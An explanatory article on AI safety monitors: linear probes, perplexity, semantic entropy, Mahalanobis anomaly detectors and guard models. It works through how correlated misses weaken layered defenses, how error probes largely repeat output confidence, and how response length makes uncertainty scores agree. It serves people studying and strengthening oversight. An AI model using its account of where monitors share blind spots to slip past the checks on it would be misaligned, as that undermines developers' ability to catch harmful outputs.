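# Do different monitors of an AI model's internal states measure the same thing?

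## What the monitors read, and why it matters whether they agree

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Companies that deploy these models often run monitors alongside them. A monitor is an automatic detector that scores each case and flags it if the score crosses a set threshold. Some monitors look for dangerous requests, some for false or deceptive answers, and some for inputs unlike anything in a reference collection. An internal-state monitor computes its score from the model's activations (the vectors of numbers that the network computes at each layer), attention or output probabilities, rather than from the model's text alone.

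No monitor catches everything, so developers use several. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes this strategy, usually called defense in depth, as using several layers of protection so that if one fails, another may still prevent the harm. The report compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each covering the holes in its neighbors. This works only if the holes are in different places. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safeguards for AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, says the layers should rely on partially independent observations and models rather than simply duplicate each other. Whether a given set of monitors meets this condition depends on what each one computes.

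### Five kinds of monitor

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, turns each token into a vector and passes it through a series of layers, each of which adds an update to the vector. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. The system draws a token from those probabilities and repeats the cycle until the answer is complete. A monitor can read the model at any of these stages.

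**Linear probes** take it from the activations. A probe multiplies each entry of an activation vector by a weight and adds up the results. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. For a text of n tokens, the simplest version computes

score = (1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ),

where xⱼ is the activation vector at token j, in a layer near the middle of the network, and w is the vector of weights. Training adjusts w on labeled examples until harmful texts tend to score high and harmless texts low, while the language model itself stays fixed. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little cost, and Google has put misuse probes into user-facing versions of Gemini. The linear probes in *Telling FIBS* (2026) use much the same arithmetic with falsehood as the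 label. They read six layers, from 30% to 90% of the way through the network.

**Token-probability scores** use the probabilities that the model outputs at the end of each step. The simplest is output confidence, the probability of the most likely next token. For a whole answer, a common choice is perplexity, which is calculated by averaging the negative logarithms of the tokens' probabilities and exponentiating the result. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 has a perplexity of about 1.67, against 1.11 if both had probability 0.9. These scores usually serve as uncertainty estimators, which estimate how unsure the model is, but they can also serve as anomaly detectors. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict safe conversations token by token and treated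 high perplexity as a sign that a new conversation was unusual.

**Sampling-based scores** need several complete answers to the same question. The best-known example is semantic entropy, which *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) computes from ten answers. The method groups the answers by meaning, placing two in the same group if each implies the other, and then calculates the entropy −Σ p log p, where p is the share of probability in each group. "Paris" and "It's Paris" fall into one group, although a score based on exact wording would treat them as different. In the simplest version, which only counts answers, ten answers with one meaning give an entropy of 0, and an even split between two meanings gives 0.69. The method is known to miss errors that a model repeats every time, because wrong answers that all have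 the same meaning also score 0.

Researchers mostly compare such scores using AUROC, the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one. If two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two right answers score 0.5 and 0.1, three of the four pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of task and model, all with older models such as LLaMA 2. Entropy computed over exact wordings averaged 0.691, and a classifier trained on the model's final hidden state averaged 0.687.

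**Anomaly detectors** need no examples of bad behavior, only a reference set of trusted cases. The version in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) records the mean μ and the covariance Σ of the activations in each layer over such a set, and then scores a new activation x by its Mahalanobis distance,

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

This is the distance from the mean, with each direction measured in units of how much the trusted cases vary along it. For example, if the trusted values of a single number average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a new value of 16 is at distance 3. A large distance means the case is unfamiliar, but not necessarily dangerous.

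**Separate classifiers** are other networks that read the text. Feng and colleagues trained guard models, which are language models with an added output that estimates the probability that a conversation is unsafe. Kramár and colleagues instead prompted a general-purpose Gemini model to classify each request. A separate classifier doesn't need access to the monitored model's activations, but it can double the cost of each request if it is about as capable as that model.

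A monitor's name does not always indicate what the monitor reads. In Feng and colleagues' main experiments, the Mahalanobis detector used activations from the guard model because they worked better than those from a pretrained model. So two monitors with different names and formulas depended on the same network.

### How one reading determines another

The stages of the computation are not separate sources of information, because each is a function of the one before it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) arranges them in a chain. Each component of the network writes updates, which sum to an activation vector called the hidden state. The final matrix turns the hidden state into token probabilities, and grouping answers by meaning turns those probabilities into a distribution over meanings. Each step also discards information. For example, many different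 sets of updates add up to the same hidden state, and many wordings share a meaning.

A monitor that reads the last hidden state could therefore, in principle, compute anything that a monitor could compute from the token probabilities. A probe on that state may carry information that output confidence lacks, or it may have learned to reproduce output confidence, and we can't tell which from the probe's formula.

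Liang and colleagues measured how much the earlier stages add when predicting whether an answer is correct. They trained classifiers on growing sets of features, starting with the last stage, the meanings of sampled answers. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.871. Adding token probabilities raised it to 0.884, hidden states to 0.908 and component updates to 0.910. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, AUROC ranged from 0.796 to 0.807 across the feature sets. Most of what these classifiers could extract about correctness was therefore already present in the meanings of the answers. The study tested only correctness, and a probe for deception or sabotage might behave differently.

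### Three meanings of "the same quantity"

Two monitors whose scores rise and fall together may be related in quite different ways, and only some of these weaken a stack.

Two monitors may compute **the same function up to rescaling**. For example, if a developer fits a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) to the trusted activations, the logarithm of its density at x equals a constant minus d(x)²/2, where d(x) is the Mahalanobis distance. A "distance" monitor and a "density" monitor built on that fit therefore order all cases identically, and at matching thresholds they miss the same ones. Rank correlation is the natural statistic for finding such pairs. Spearman's version, which runs from −1 to 1, compares only the order in which two scores place the cases, so stretching or squeezing either score leaves it unchanged. If two monitors order five cases identically except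 for one swap of neighbors, their Spearman correlation is 0.9.

Sometimes a developer deliberately makes two monitors measure nearly the same thing. *ShED-HD* (2025) describes semantic entropy probes, which Kossen and colleagues invented. These probes read the hidden states of a single answer and predict whether semantic entropy would be high or low, which avoids having to generate many answers. But using both semantic entropy and a probe trained to predict it means measuring the same quantity twice, once directly and once approximately.

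More often two scores have **a common cause but also private information**. If each score is the sum of a shared signal and a private part, and all three components are independent with equal variance, the scores correlate at 0.5. The second monitor's value depends on whether its private part reveals dangerous cases that the first misses or is only noise. A good AUROC doesn't show which is true. Liang and colleagues split the final hidden state into the directions that most strongly affect the token probabilities and the rest, which affect them only weakly. The weaker directions predicted correctness well on their own but added almost nothing to a classifier that already used the stronger ones.

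Feng and colleagues found that combining different kinds of monitor caught more unsafe conversations than combining several guard models. They set every monitor to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations and measured recall, the share of unsafe conversations flagged, on eight test sets, seven of them unlike the training data. One guard model averaged 38.8%. Taking the highest score from five guard models gave an average of 37.1%, because their outputs were so highly correlated that the group behaved much like a single model. Combining a guard model with perplexity and Mahalanobis distance gave an average of 45.7%.

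Finally, two scores may correlate only because both track the truth. Good monitors should agree to some extent, since both flag many dangerous cases and pass most harmless ones. Epidemiologists face the same problem with diagnostic tests. *Prevalence of respiratory disease in Irish preweaned dairy calves*, which compares ultrasound with clinical scoring, explains the assumption of conditional independence, under which the disease alone accounts for the association between the two results. According to *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, if the tests agree more than their accuracy predicts, something besides the disease must connect them. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* considers conditional independence a reasonable assumption only for tests with different biological bases, such as one that detects visible changes in tissue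 and one that detects genetic material.

Agreement of this kind is harmless. For example, suppose two monitors each flag 90 of 100 dangerous cases and 10 of 100 harmless ones, and their errors are independent within each group. Their flags then overlap on 81 dangerous cases and 1 harmless case. Over all 200 cases, the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation for two yes/no outcomes, is 0.64. Even with a correlation this high, only 1 of the 100 dangerous cases is missed by both monitors.

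Partial correlation measures how strongly two scores correlate after accounting for a third quantity. Here it removes the agreement that arises only because both monitors track the truth. It starts from the correlation between the two scores, subtracts the product of their correlations with the third quantity, and rescales the result. In this example, each monitor's flags correlate at 0.8 with the truth and at 0.64 with the other monitor's flags. Since 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, the partial correlation is zero. If the flags correlated at 0.8 with each other as well, the partial correlation would be 0.44, and the monitors would share something beyond the truth.

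Phi over all cases also depends on how many of them are dangerous. If only 1% are, which is closer to ordinary traffic, phi for the same two monitors falls from 0.64 to about 0.07, but the joint miss rate (the share of dangerous cases that every monitor misses) remains 1%. A correlation over all traffic is therefore a very poor measure of protection, and researchers need to calculate it separately among the dangerous cases, where errors are misses, and among the harmless ones, where errors are false alarms.

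### The joint miss rate of two monitors

For two monitors that score the same input, the joint miss rate follows from three numbers. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of dangerous cases that each one misses, and let φ be the phi coefficient between their misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, state the identity:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The product p₁p₂ would be the joint miss rate if the two monitors' misses were independent. The other term is the covariance of the two misses, which is φ multiplied by both standard deviations. The identity holds exactly for any pair of yes/no outcomes, however the monitors work.

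Suppose each monitor misses 10% of dangerous cases. If the misses are independent, the pair misses 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If they are correlated with φ = 0.6, the pair misses 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 6.4%. The second monitor still helps, because it catches 36% of what the first lets through. Alotaibi and Ahmed show more generally that another monitor reduces misses whenever it catches anything the first does not. But correlation reduces the benefit, and a developer who multiplied the two miss rates in this example would underestimate the pair's miss rate by a factor of more than six.

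φ can understate the overlap when the monitors differ in strength. Suppose one misses 10% of dangerous cases and the other 40%, and the weaker monitor misses every case that the stronger one misses. The weaker monitor is then useless as a backup, but φ is only 0.41, the highest value that these miss rates allow. The joint miss rate, here 10%, is easier to interpret. A high φ also does not prove that two monitors work alike, since some cases are hard for almost any detector. The identity applies only when both monitors run in parallel on the same unchanged input. If one defense layer rewrites the prompt before it reaches the next, the figures no longer describe the same event.

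Among harmless cases, correlation has the opposite effect. If a flag from either monitor is enough to stop a response, two monitors that raise false alarms on the same cases disturb fewer users than two that raise them on different ones. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) calculate this trade-off in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* for a repeated bowel cancer test that misses 10% of cancers and wrongly flags 9.9% of healthy patients. The table restates their results as error rates, assuming the same correlation among patients with and without cancer.

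| Assumed correlation | Cancers that both tests miss | Healthy patients whom at least one test flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 18.9% |
| 0.25 | 3.2% | 16.6% |
| 0.50 | 5.5% | 14.4% |
| 0.75 | 7.8% | 12.2% |

Ideally, then, two monitors would miss failures independently but raise mostly the same false alarms. Real pairs may not fit this pattern. When Feng and colleagues tested harmless conversations translated into Swahili, the guard model flagged none of them, while the guard model combined with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. The distance detector's sensitivity to unfamiliar input, which helped it find new kinds of failure, also caused these false alarms. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set cut the rate to 7.6% without lowering average recall.

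Fanshawe and colleagues also had results from patients who took the cancer test twice. The first test found nine of the ten cancers, and the repeat missed the same one. If the two tests had been independent, together they would be expected to find 99% of cancers. The repeat also raised the share of patients without cancer who had at least one false alarm from 9.9% to 13.6%. The correlation between the two results was 0.67 among the ten patients with cancer and 0.48 among the 1,299 without. Because only ten patients had cancer, a different result for one of them could have changed the first correlation considerably. Tests of AI monitors have the same problem when dangerous cases are rare, because the correlation that matters most for safety is then estimated from the least data.

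## Error probes that mostly repeat the model's output confidence

An error probe is a linear probe trained to predict where a model makes mistakes. Developers would like to use one alongside output confidence to catch the mistakes a model makes confidently. Researchers often compare a probe with random directions or shuffled labels, but a probe that only reproduced output confidence would pass both checks.

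In 2026 one researcher ran a stricter test on open models from several families, including GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Qwen. Accounting for output confidence typically removed more than half of the correlation between the probes and the models' errors. A real correlation remained in many models, but in a few there was almost none left.

### Taking confidence out of the probe's score

The probes predict token loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9. If the text continues with "Paris", the loss is 0.11. If it continues with a word the model gave a probability of 0.02, the loss is 3.9. Output confidence is 0.9 in both cases, so a second monitor would be valuable if it could tell them apart.

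To train a probe on this difference, the researcher first fitted a linear regression to predict each token's loss from output confidence and the activation norm (the length of the activation vector). The researcher labeled tokens 1 if their actual loss was higher than predicted (a positive residual) and 0 otherwise, then trained a linear probe on a middle layer to predict these labels on Wikipedia text.

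A probe trained this way may still pick up confidence, so the evaluation controls for it again with a partial rank correlation. For a single control, the formula is

partial correlation = (r₁ − r₂r₃) / √((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²)),

where r₁ is the rank correlation between probe and loss, r₂ is the one between probe and lack of confidence, and r₃ is the one between lack of confidence and loss. For example, if r₁ = 0.6, r₂ = 0.5 and r₃ = 0.8, the partial correlation is 0.38. If r₂ were 0.75 instead, it would be zero, because the probe would correlate with loss only by tracking confidence.

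Output confidence is one number from the output distribution, and a probe might be tracking another feature of that distribution, such as how evenly the model spreads the remaining probability. The researcher therefore trained a small neural network on the entire last-layer activation vector, which determines every token probability, and added its predictions to the controls. Any correlation that remains comes from information in the middle layer that the network couldn't recover from the last layer.

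### How much of the correlation survives

On the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, the probe's scores correlate with token loss at 0.514. Controlling for output confidence lowers this to 0.289, or to 0.319 if the control allows for a nonlinear relationship with confidence. Controlling for activation norm makes no difference. Adding the entropy of the output distribution to the standard controls lowers the correlation to 0.211, and using the last-layer network as a control lowers it to 0.140.

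The signal that output confidence doesn't explain is small, but it doesn't look like an artifact of the method. Probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.014, and simple hand-designed statistics of the same activations failed to predict the target. Twenty probes trained on one late layer of GPT-2 from different random starting points averaged 0.282 and barely differed. But they all used the same text and activations, so their agreement doesn't show how much the result would vary on other data.

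Across 14 models, controlling for confidence and norm removed an average of 60.3% of the probes' correlation with loss, from 43.8% for GPT-2 to 75.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The controls can also change which probe looks better. Without the controls, the correlation is 0.650 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.514 for GPT-2. With them, Qwen's correlation drops to 0.240, below GPT-2's, and also controlling for entropy lowers it to 0.103. A developer who compared only the raw correlations would expect the Qwen probe to add more to confidence than the GPT-2 probe, but it adds less.

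A drop in correlation doesn't show what share of the probe's signal is confidence, so we can't conclude that the share is 60%. In the example above, the correlation falls by 36%, from 0.6 to 0.38. In the same data, the probe explains 36% of the variation in loss on its own (0.6 squared) but only 5% beyond what confidence already explains, so by this measure about 85% of its contribution is redundant.

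In the study's own results on Pythia 410M, controlling for activation norm alone raised the correlation from 0.175 to 0.212, which would give norm a negative share. Another analysis controlled for confidence, entropy, token frequency and the Mahalanobis distance of the activation from typical ones. Together these controls accounted for about 67% of the signal, but the part attributed to confidence ranged from −2% to 26%, depending on the order in which the controls were added. This is because confidence and entropy overlap, and the part they share is attributed to whichever is added first. The evidence supports a heavy overlap between these probes and the output distribution, but not a precise percentage for confidence.

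### Independence depends on the model

The amount left over varies widely, even between closely related models. The table gives the correlation between probe and loss at each model's best layer.

| Model | After controlling for confidence and norm | After also controlling for the last-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.11 | 0.00 |
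| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The Pythia models make the cleanest comparison because they were all trained on the same data in the same order and differ mainly in architecture. The three versions with 24 layers and 16 attention heads score between 0.10 and 0.11, while the six other configurations score between 0.21 and 0.38. Size doesn't explain the gap, since Pythia 1B does well and is between two of the weak models in size. Using a nonlinear probe didn't close the gap. Because the weak models share both the layer count and the head count, the comparison can't show which of the two matters, or whether either does on its own.

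Checkpoints saved during training suggest that the weak models have the information early on and later lose it. Early in training, Pythia 1.4B had a correlation of 0.31 after the standard controls, slightly higher than Pythia 1B at the same point. Its correlation then fell to 0.11, recovered to 0.21 and ended at 0.11, although by then it had become better than Pythia 1B at predicting text. Because of these swings, a single measurement during training might be misleading.

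Outside Pythia, the pattern follows no simple rule. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have the same number of layers and heads and the same vector length, yet Mistral keeps more than three times as much. They differ in training, as do most of the other pairs. A developer therefore can't assume that a probe that adds information beyond confidence on one model will do so on its successor, and would have to measure the overlap again.

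### What the remainder catches

The practical claim is that when the probe and output confidence each flag 20% of cases, the probe catches errors that confidence misses, and these make up about one in eight of all the model's errors. The researcher applied probes trained on Wikipedia text to question answering, with three models and three sets of questions. In seven of the nine combinations, the errors that only the probe caught were between 10.9% and 13.4% of all errors. In the other two, both with Phi-3 Mini, they were 6.6% and 4.1%.

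Any second score catches some errors that the first misses, even if it flags cases at random. On ordinary text with GPT-2, where an "error" is any token with above-median loss, errors that the probe caught and confidence missed made up 14.9% of all errors at the 20% flag rate. With a random score in place of the probe, the figure would have been 13.0%. This implies that confidence caught about 35% of errors, because random flagging would catch a fifth of the remaining 65%. Adding the probe cuts the share of errors missed from 65% to about 50%, compared with 52% for random flags.

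The researcher did not calculate such a baseline for question answering, but we can bound it. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct answered 40% of questions from a medical exam incorrectly, and its probe caught 13.4% of those errors that its confidence did not also catch. If confidence were perfect, it would flag half of the errors, and random flags would catch another 10% of the total. If confidence were no better than chance, random flags would add 16%. The probe's 13.4% is within this range, so it is not evidence that the probe did better than random flags.

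The catch rate is also only slightly lower in models where the independent signal has nearly vanished. On ordinary text it was 11.6% for Llama 3.2 3B and 12.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 13.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The probe beats the random score by a larger margin on GPT-2 when each monitor flags only 10% of tokens, 10.8% to 8.1%. But confidence had higher precision than the probe at every flag rate tested, so a developer who can accept more flags might catch more errors by just lowering the confidence threshold.

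The results are worst for confident falsehoods, the errors for which a second monitor would matter most. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the probes' AUROC for detecting fluent, confident, wrong answers was 0.499, 0.568 and 0.556 for the three models, close to guessing. This is partly because the probes were trained to predict token loss, which measures how well the model predicted the next word of a text, and a model that has learned a popular myth predicts its wording very well. A probe trained on labels for truth or deception might retain more information beyond confidence, or less. The study has a single author and covers no model above 32 billion parameters, so its figures may not hold for the largest current systems.

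### A shared origin for answers and uncertainty

In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation for the overlap. They tested whether models compute their uncertainty in the same components as their answers, using eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters and five sets of questions that mostly require recalling facts. They sampled 32 answers to each question and trained a probe on the last layer to predict, before the model had written anything, what share of the answers would be correct.

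They then ran the model normally, and again with the tokens naming the question's subject replaced by zeros, which lowered both the probability of the right answer and the probe's estimate. In further runs, they kept the zeros but restored the activations from the normal run at one location at a time. If answers and uncertainty share components, restoring a location that recovers half of the lost answer probability should also recover half of the drop in the probe's estimate. This proportional relationship explained more than 60% of the variation in the answer's probability for most questions.

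Switching off whole components gave weaker agreement. The change in the probe's output explained a median of 33% of the variation in accuracy, although the match was better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset. Teplica and colleagues conclude that the components are "largely, albeit not entirely" the same.

Shared components do not prove that two monitors miss the same errors. The probe reads the last layer, so damage to almost any earlier part of the network can disturb both the probe and the answer. The main repair analysis also left out questions on which the model gave the right answer a probability of 5% or less, including its confident errors. In some of those cases the probe appeared to follow the path of the model's preferred wrong answer, as it would if it missed the same errors as confidence. But the probe and confidence can also move in opposite directions.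 When the researchers restored the activation at the word "Google" in a question about who owns Google Street View, the model became less likely to answer "Google", while the probe became more certain that the model knew the answer.

### Head-to-head comparisons with confidence

If error probes mostly repeat the model's output confidence, they shouldn't predict errors much better than that confidence does. Several comparisons from 2026 fit this, on tasks quite different from predicting the next word.

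Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, studied diffusion language models, which write code by repeatedly revising a partly masked text. They measured how well each score separates passing from failing attempts at the same programming problem, so that recognizing hard problems would not improve a score's result. On DiffuCoder-7B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.842, compared with 0.838 for token entropy and 0.798 for a confidence score computed with the answer masked. On Qwen2.5-Coder, a conventional model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.677, compared with 0.703 for the probability of the completed program. The DiffuCoder result comes from only 95 attempts at 19 problems. Miglani and colleagues also chose the best layer using the same results they reported, which tends to inflate the probe's AUROC, so its lead of 0.004 does not show that it is better than token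 entropy.

*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) reports a similar result on 135 families of physics problems. It compares a probe with other ways to predict whether a model's answers are sensitive to shortcuts. The probe's AUROC was 0.033 higher than that of a baseline fitted to output entropy, but the 95% interval ran from −0.074 to 0.141. At a threshold a developer might use, where each method raised false alarms on 10% of the unaffected families, the probe missed 71% of the sensitive ones and the entropy baseline missed 64%. The probe had a much larger advantage over weaker baselines. For example, its AUROC was 0.16 higher than that of a classifier that read the model's written reasoning.

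*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores as probabilities, using answers from Qwen3.5-9B. After each score was rescaled on separate data, a linear probe had the lowest Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. The probe's Brier score was 0.184, slightly below the 0.187 for the best score based on the model's outputs. But the probe had a worse calibration error, 0.072 against 0.016, meaning that its probabilities matched the actual frequency of correct answers less closely.

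Two scores with the same AUROC can fail on different cases, so a better test is to add the probe to a predictor that already uses the signals that are easier to obtain. In *Confidence Without Cause*, adding activations to a combination of other predictors raised AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, though the interval for the gain just included zero. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer gain over a baseline that used no activations or token probabilities, only eleven features of the written reasoning, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracked. The baseline reached an AUROC of 0.78 for a model with 4 billion parameters and 0.77 for one with 8 billion, while the probe reached 0.81 on both. Adding the probe's score to the text features improved prediction, but the probe alone beat the baseline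 by less than 0.05, the minimum the researchers had set in advance for claiming that it used information in the activations.

A probe and the model's confidence may agree partly because both reflect how difficult the question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests whether activations early in the reasoning predict a correct answer better than answer length, token confidence and question difficulty do. When the test controlled for difficulty, activations added little to comparisons between answers to different questions, but they still helped to distinguish between two answers to the same question. A probe might therefore help to choose between two attempts at a question even if it is nearly useless for finding the questions a model will get wrong.

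A probe's results also depend on what it learned to predict. At the usual cutoff, the main probe in Subhnil and colleagues' experiments missed 81% of the 8-billion-parameter model's failures in which a single step had made a recoverable attempt unrecoverable. It missed 47% of those in which the model could still have reached the right answer by trying again. A second probe read the same activations, from the same layers, but was trained with different labels and a different procedure. It reversed the order, scoring the first kind of failure as less likely to be correct than the second. The main probe's difficulty with the first kind was therefore not simply due to a lack of information in those layers.

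Probes can also detect things other than errors in the final answer. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes probes that detect whether a model is calculating with corrupted input. The corruption is clearly detectable in the activations, while the model's stated confidence mostly reflects whether the final output looks plausible. However, the confidence a model states in words or numbers can differ from its token probabilities, so a probe that outperforms stated confidence does not necessarily outperform output confidence based on those probabilities.

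## Forty-six uncertainty scores that fall into a few groups

Developers can choose from dozens of uncertainty estimators beyond output confidence, many of which need extra samples, extra models or access to the network's internals. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 of them on the same responses. The best ones fell into three groups, and some estimators in the same group had very different formulas.

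The researchers used four tasks to test how well each score detects hallucinations, which are statements unsupported by the evidence the model was supposed to use. In RAGTruth, models summarize supplied documents or answer questions about them, and human annotators mark unsupported passages. A response counts as hallucinated if it contains any marked passage. Models answer from memory in PreciseWikiQA, which requires short facts, and LongWiki, which requires long answers. In NonExistentRefusal, models get questions about invented entities, which they should decline to describe. A larger Llama model judged the responses in the last three tasks, and replacing it with a Qwen model barely changed how the scores ranked.

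There were twelve panels, one for each combination of three models and four tasks, with about 2,000 responses in each. The models were Mistral 7B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, chosen because RAGTruth has human labels for their responses. All three are small and date from 2023, so the results may not hold for current systems.

### Five very different formulas

The simplest of the leading scores is sequence probability, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its whole response:

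score = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ),

where pⱼ is the probability of the jth token. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores 1.02. Perplexity averages the same logarithms, while this score adds them up, so it tends to grow with length. An answer of ten tokens with probability 0.9 each scores 1.05, slightly more than the two-token answer, although the model was fairly sure of every token.

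Claim-conditioned probability leaves out uncertainty that affects only the wording. At each position, it takes the ten most likely tokens, and a separate language model judges whether each one agrees with the chosen token, contradicts it or does neither. Suppose the model writes "large" with probability 0.5, and the alternatives are "big" at 0.3, "small" at 0.1 and "old" at 0.1. The score ignores "old" because it neither agrees with "large" nor contradicts it. The share of the remaining probability that agrees with "large" is 0.8/0.9, or 0.89, whereas sequence probability would use 0.5. The final score is the product of these shares over all positions, with a minus sign so that higher values mean more uncertainty.

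CocoaMSP also needs new answers to the same prompt. The researchers sampled ten, and another model rated how similar they were in meaning. CocoaMSP multiplies the sequence probability score by the average dissimilarity. A response with a sequence probability score of 1.02 would get 0.10 if the average dissimilarity were 0.1, and 0.61 if it were 0.6. An improbable response can therefore score low if the new answers mostly share one meaning.

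AttentionScore uses no output probabilities at all. As a transformer processes a token, each of its attention heads spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it. AttentionScore takes the weight aₕ(t, t) that token t gives to itself in head h of the middle layer, and computes

score = −(1/H) Σₕ Σₜ log aₕ(t, t),

where H is the number of heads. The sum runs over the prompt as well as the response. Since no weight exceeds 1, an extra token can raise the score but never lower it.

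Eccentricity needs only the text of the ten sampled answers. In its best version, a separate model estimates how likely the two answers in each pair are to contradict each other. The method then builds a graph with stronger links between compatible answers and uses the eigenvectors of a matrix describing the graph to assign each answer a position in space. The score measures how far the answers lie from their center, so an answer that contradicts the others raises it.

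### Three groups among the best scores

Agnimo and colleagues calculated rank correlations between the seven scores with the highest average AUROC. One of the seven was the number of tokens in the response, added as a baseline. Averaged over the panels, sequence probability, claim-conditioned probability and CocoaMSP correlated with one another at 0.78 or more. SentenceSAR, which combines the probabilities of the sampled answers with their similarity, belonged to the same group but correlated less strongly with the other three. AttentionScore correlated at 0.61 with token count and less with the probability-based scores. Eccentricity correlated only weakly with the rest.

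The formulas explain some of this. CocoaMSP is sequence probability multiplied by another number, so the two should agree. The match with claim-conditioned probability is more informative, because that score leaves out much of the uncertainty that sequence probability includes.

The groups also differ in where they work. The table gives each score's AUROC, averaged over the three models.

| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
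|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| CocoaMSP | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| SentenceSAR | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| AttentionScore | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Token count | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Eccentricity | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

AttentionScore and token count never differ by more than 0.02. Eccentricity is the best of the seven on both tasks that require answers from memory, but it is worse than guessing on RAGTruth. A score that behaves differently from the others is therefore not necessarily useful to combine with them.

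These scores are not accurate enough for tracking the truth to explain much of their agreement. If scores follow bell curves and half of the responses are hallucinated, a score with an AUROC of 0.65 correlates with the truth at only about 0.26. Two such scores with nothing else in common would correlate with each other at 0.26 × 0.26, or 0.07. Accounting for the truth would lower a correlation of 0.78 only to 0.76, so the scores in the first group must share something else.

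Agnimo and colleagues caution that similar rankings do not show whether combining scores would improve detection. Suppose two scores follow bell curves, correlate at 0.78 among the hallucinated responses and each miss half of them. Both would miss 39% of these responses, compared with 25% if the scores were independent and 50% if they were identical. The second score would therefore catch about a fifth of what the first missed. Whether combining them is worthwhile depends on the extra false alarms and computation, since CocoaMSP needs ten additional answers per prompt and sequence probability needs none.

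A developer also can't pick the best estimator once and reuse it everywhere. The researchers compared rankings of the estimators using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and 0 if they agree on half. Rankings for the same model on different tasks had an average τ between 0.09 and 0.13, so only about 55% of pairs stayed in the same order. Rankings for different models on the same task agreed more, with τ between 0.30 and 0.71.

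### Response length as a hidden common cause

A longer response gives a model more chances to write something unsupported. On RAGTruth, 27% of the shortest fifth of Llama 2 13B's responses contained a hallucination, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. The rate could rise this much without the model becoming less reliable as it writes more. If every sentence had an independent 10% chance of containing an unsupported claim, 27% of three-sentence responses and 85% of 18-sentence responses would contain at least one.

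Any score that grows with length will therefore detect some hallucinations. For Llama 2 13B on RAGTruth, token count alone had an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the 46 estimators. But when Agnimo and colleagues divided the responses into five bands by length, token count's AUROC averaged only 0.54 to 0.57 within a band.

Length can also make otherwise unrelated scores agree. Two scores that each correlate at 0.7 with length, and have nothing else in common, correlate at 0.49 with each other. Both would also tend to miss short responses that contain a hallucination. For Llama 2 13B, the shortest fifth of responses contains about 106 of the 1,110 hallucinated ones. Adding more scores that depend on length would do little to catch them.

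Sequence probability and perplexity differ only in that perplexity divides by length. For Llama 2 13B on RAGTruth, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.63 and perplexity 0.35. The model was usually more confident per token in its hallucinated responses than in its supported ones, and sequence probability scored above 0.5 only because the hallucinated responses were longer. For the same model on NonExistentRefusal, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.76, perplexity 0.25 and token count 0.87.

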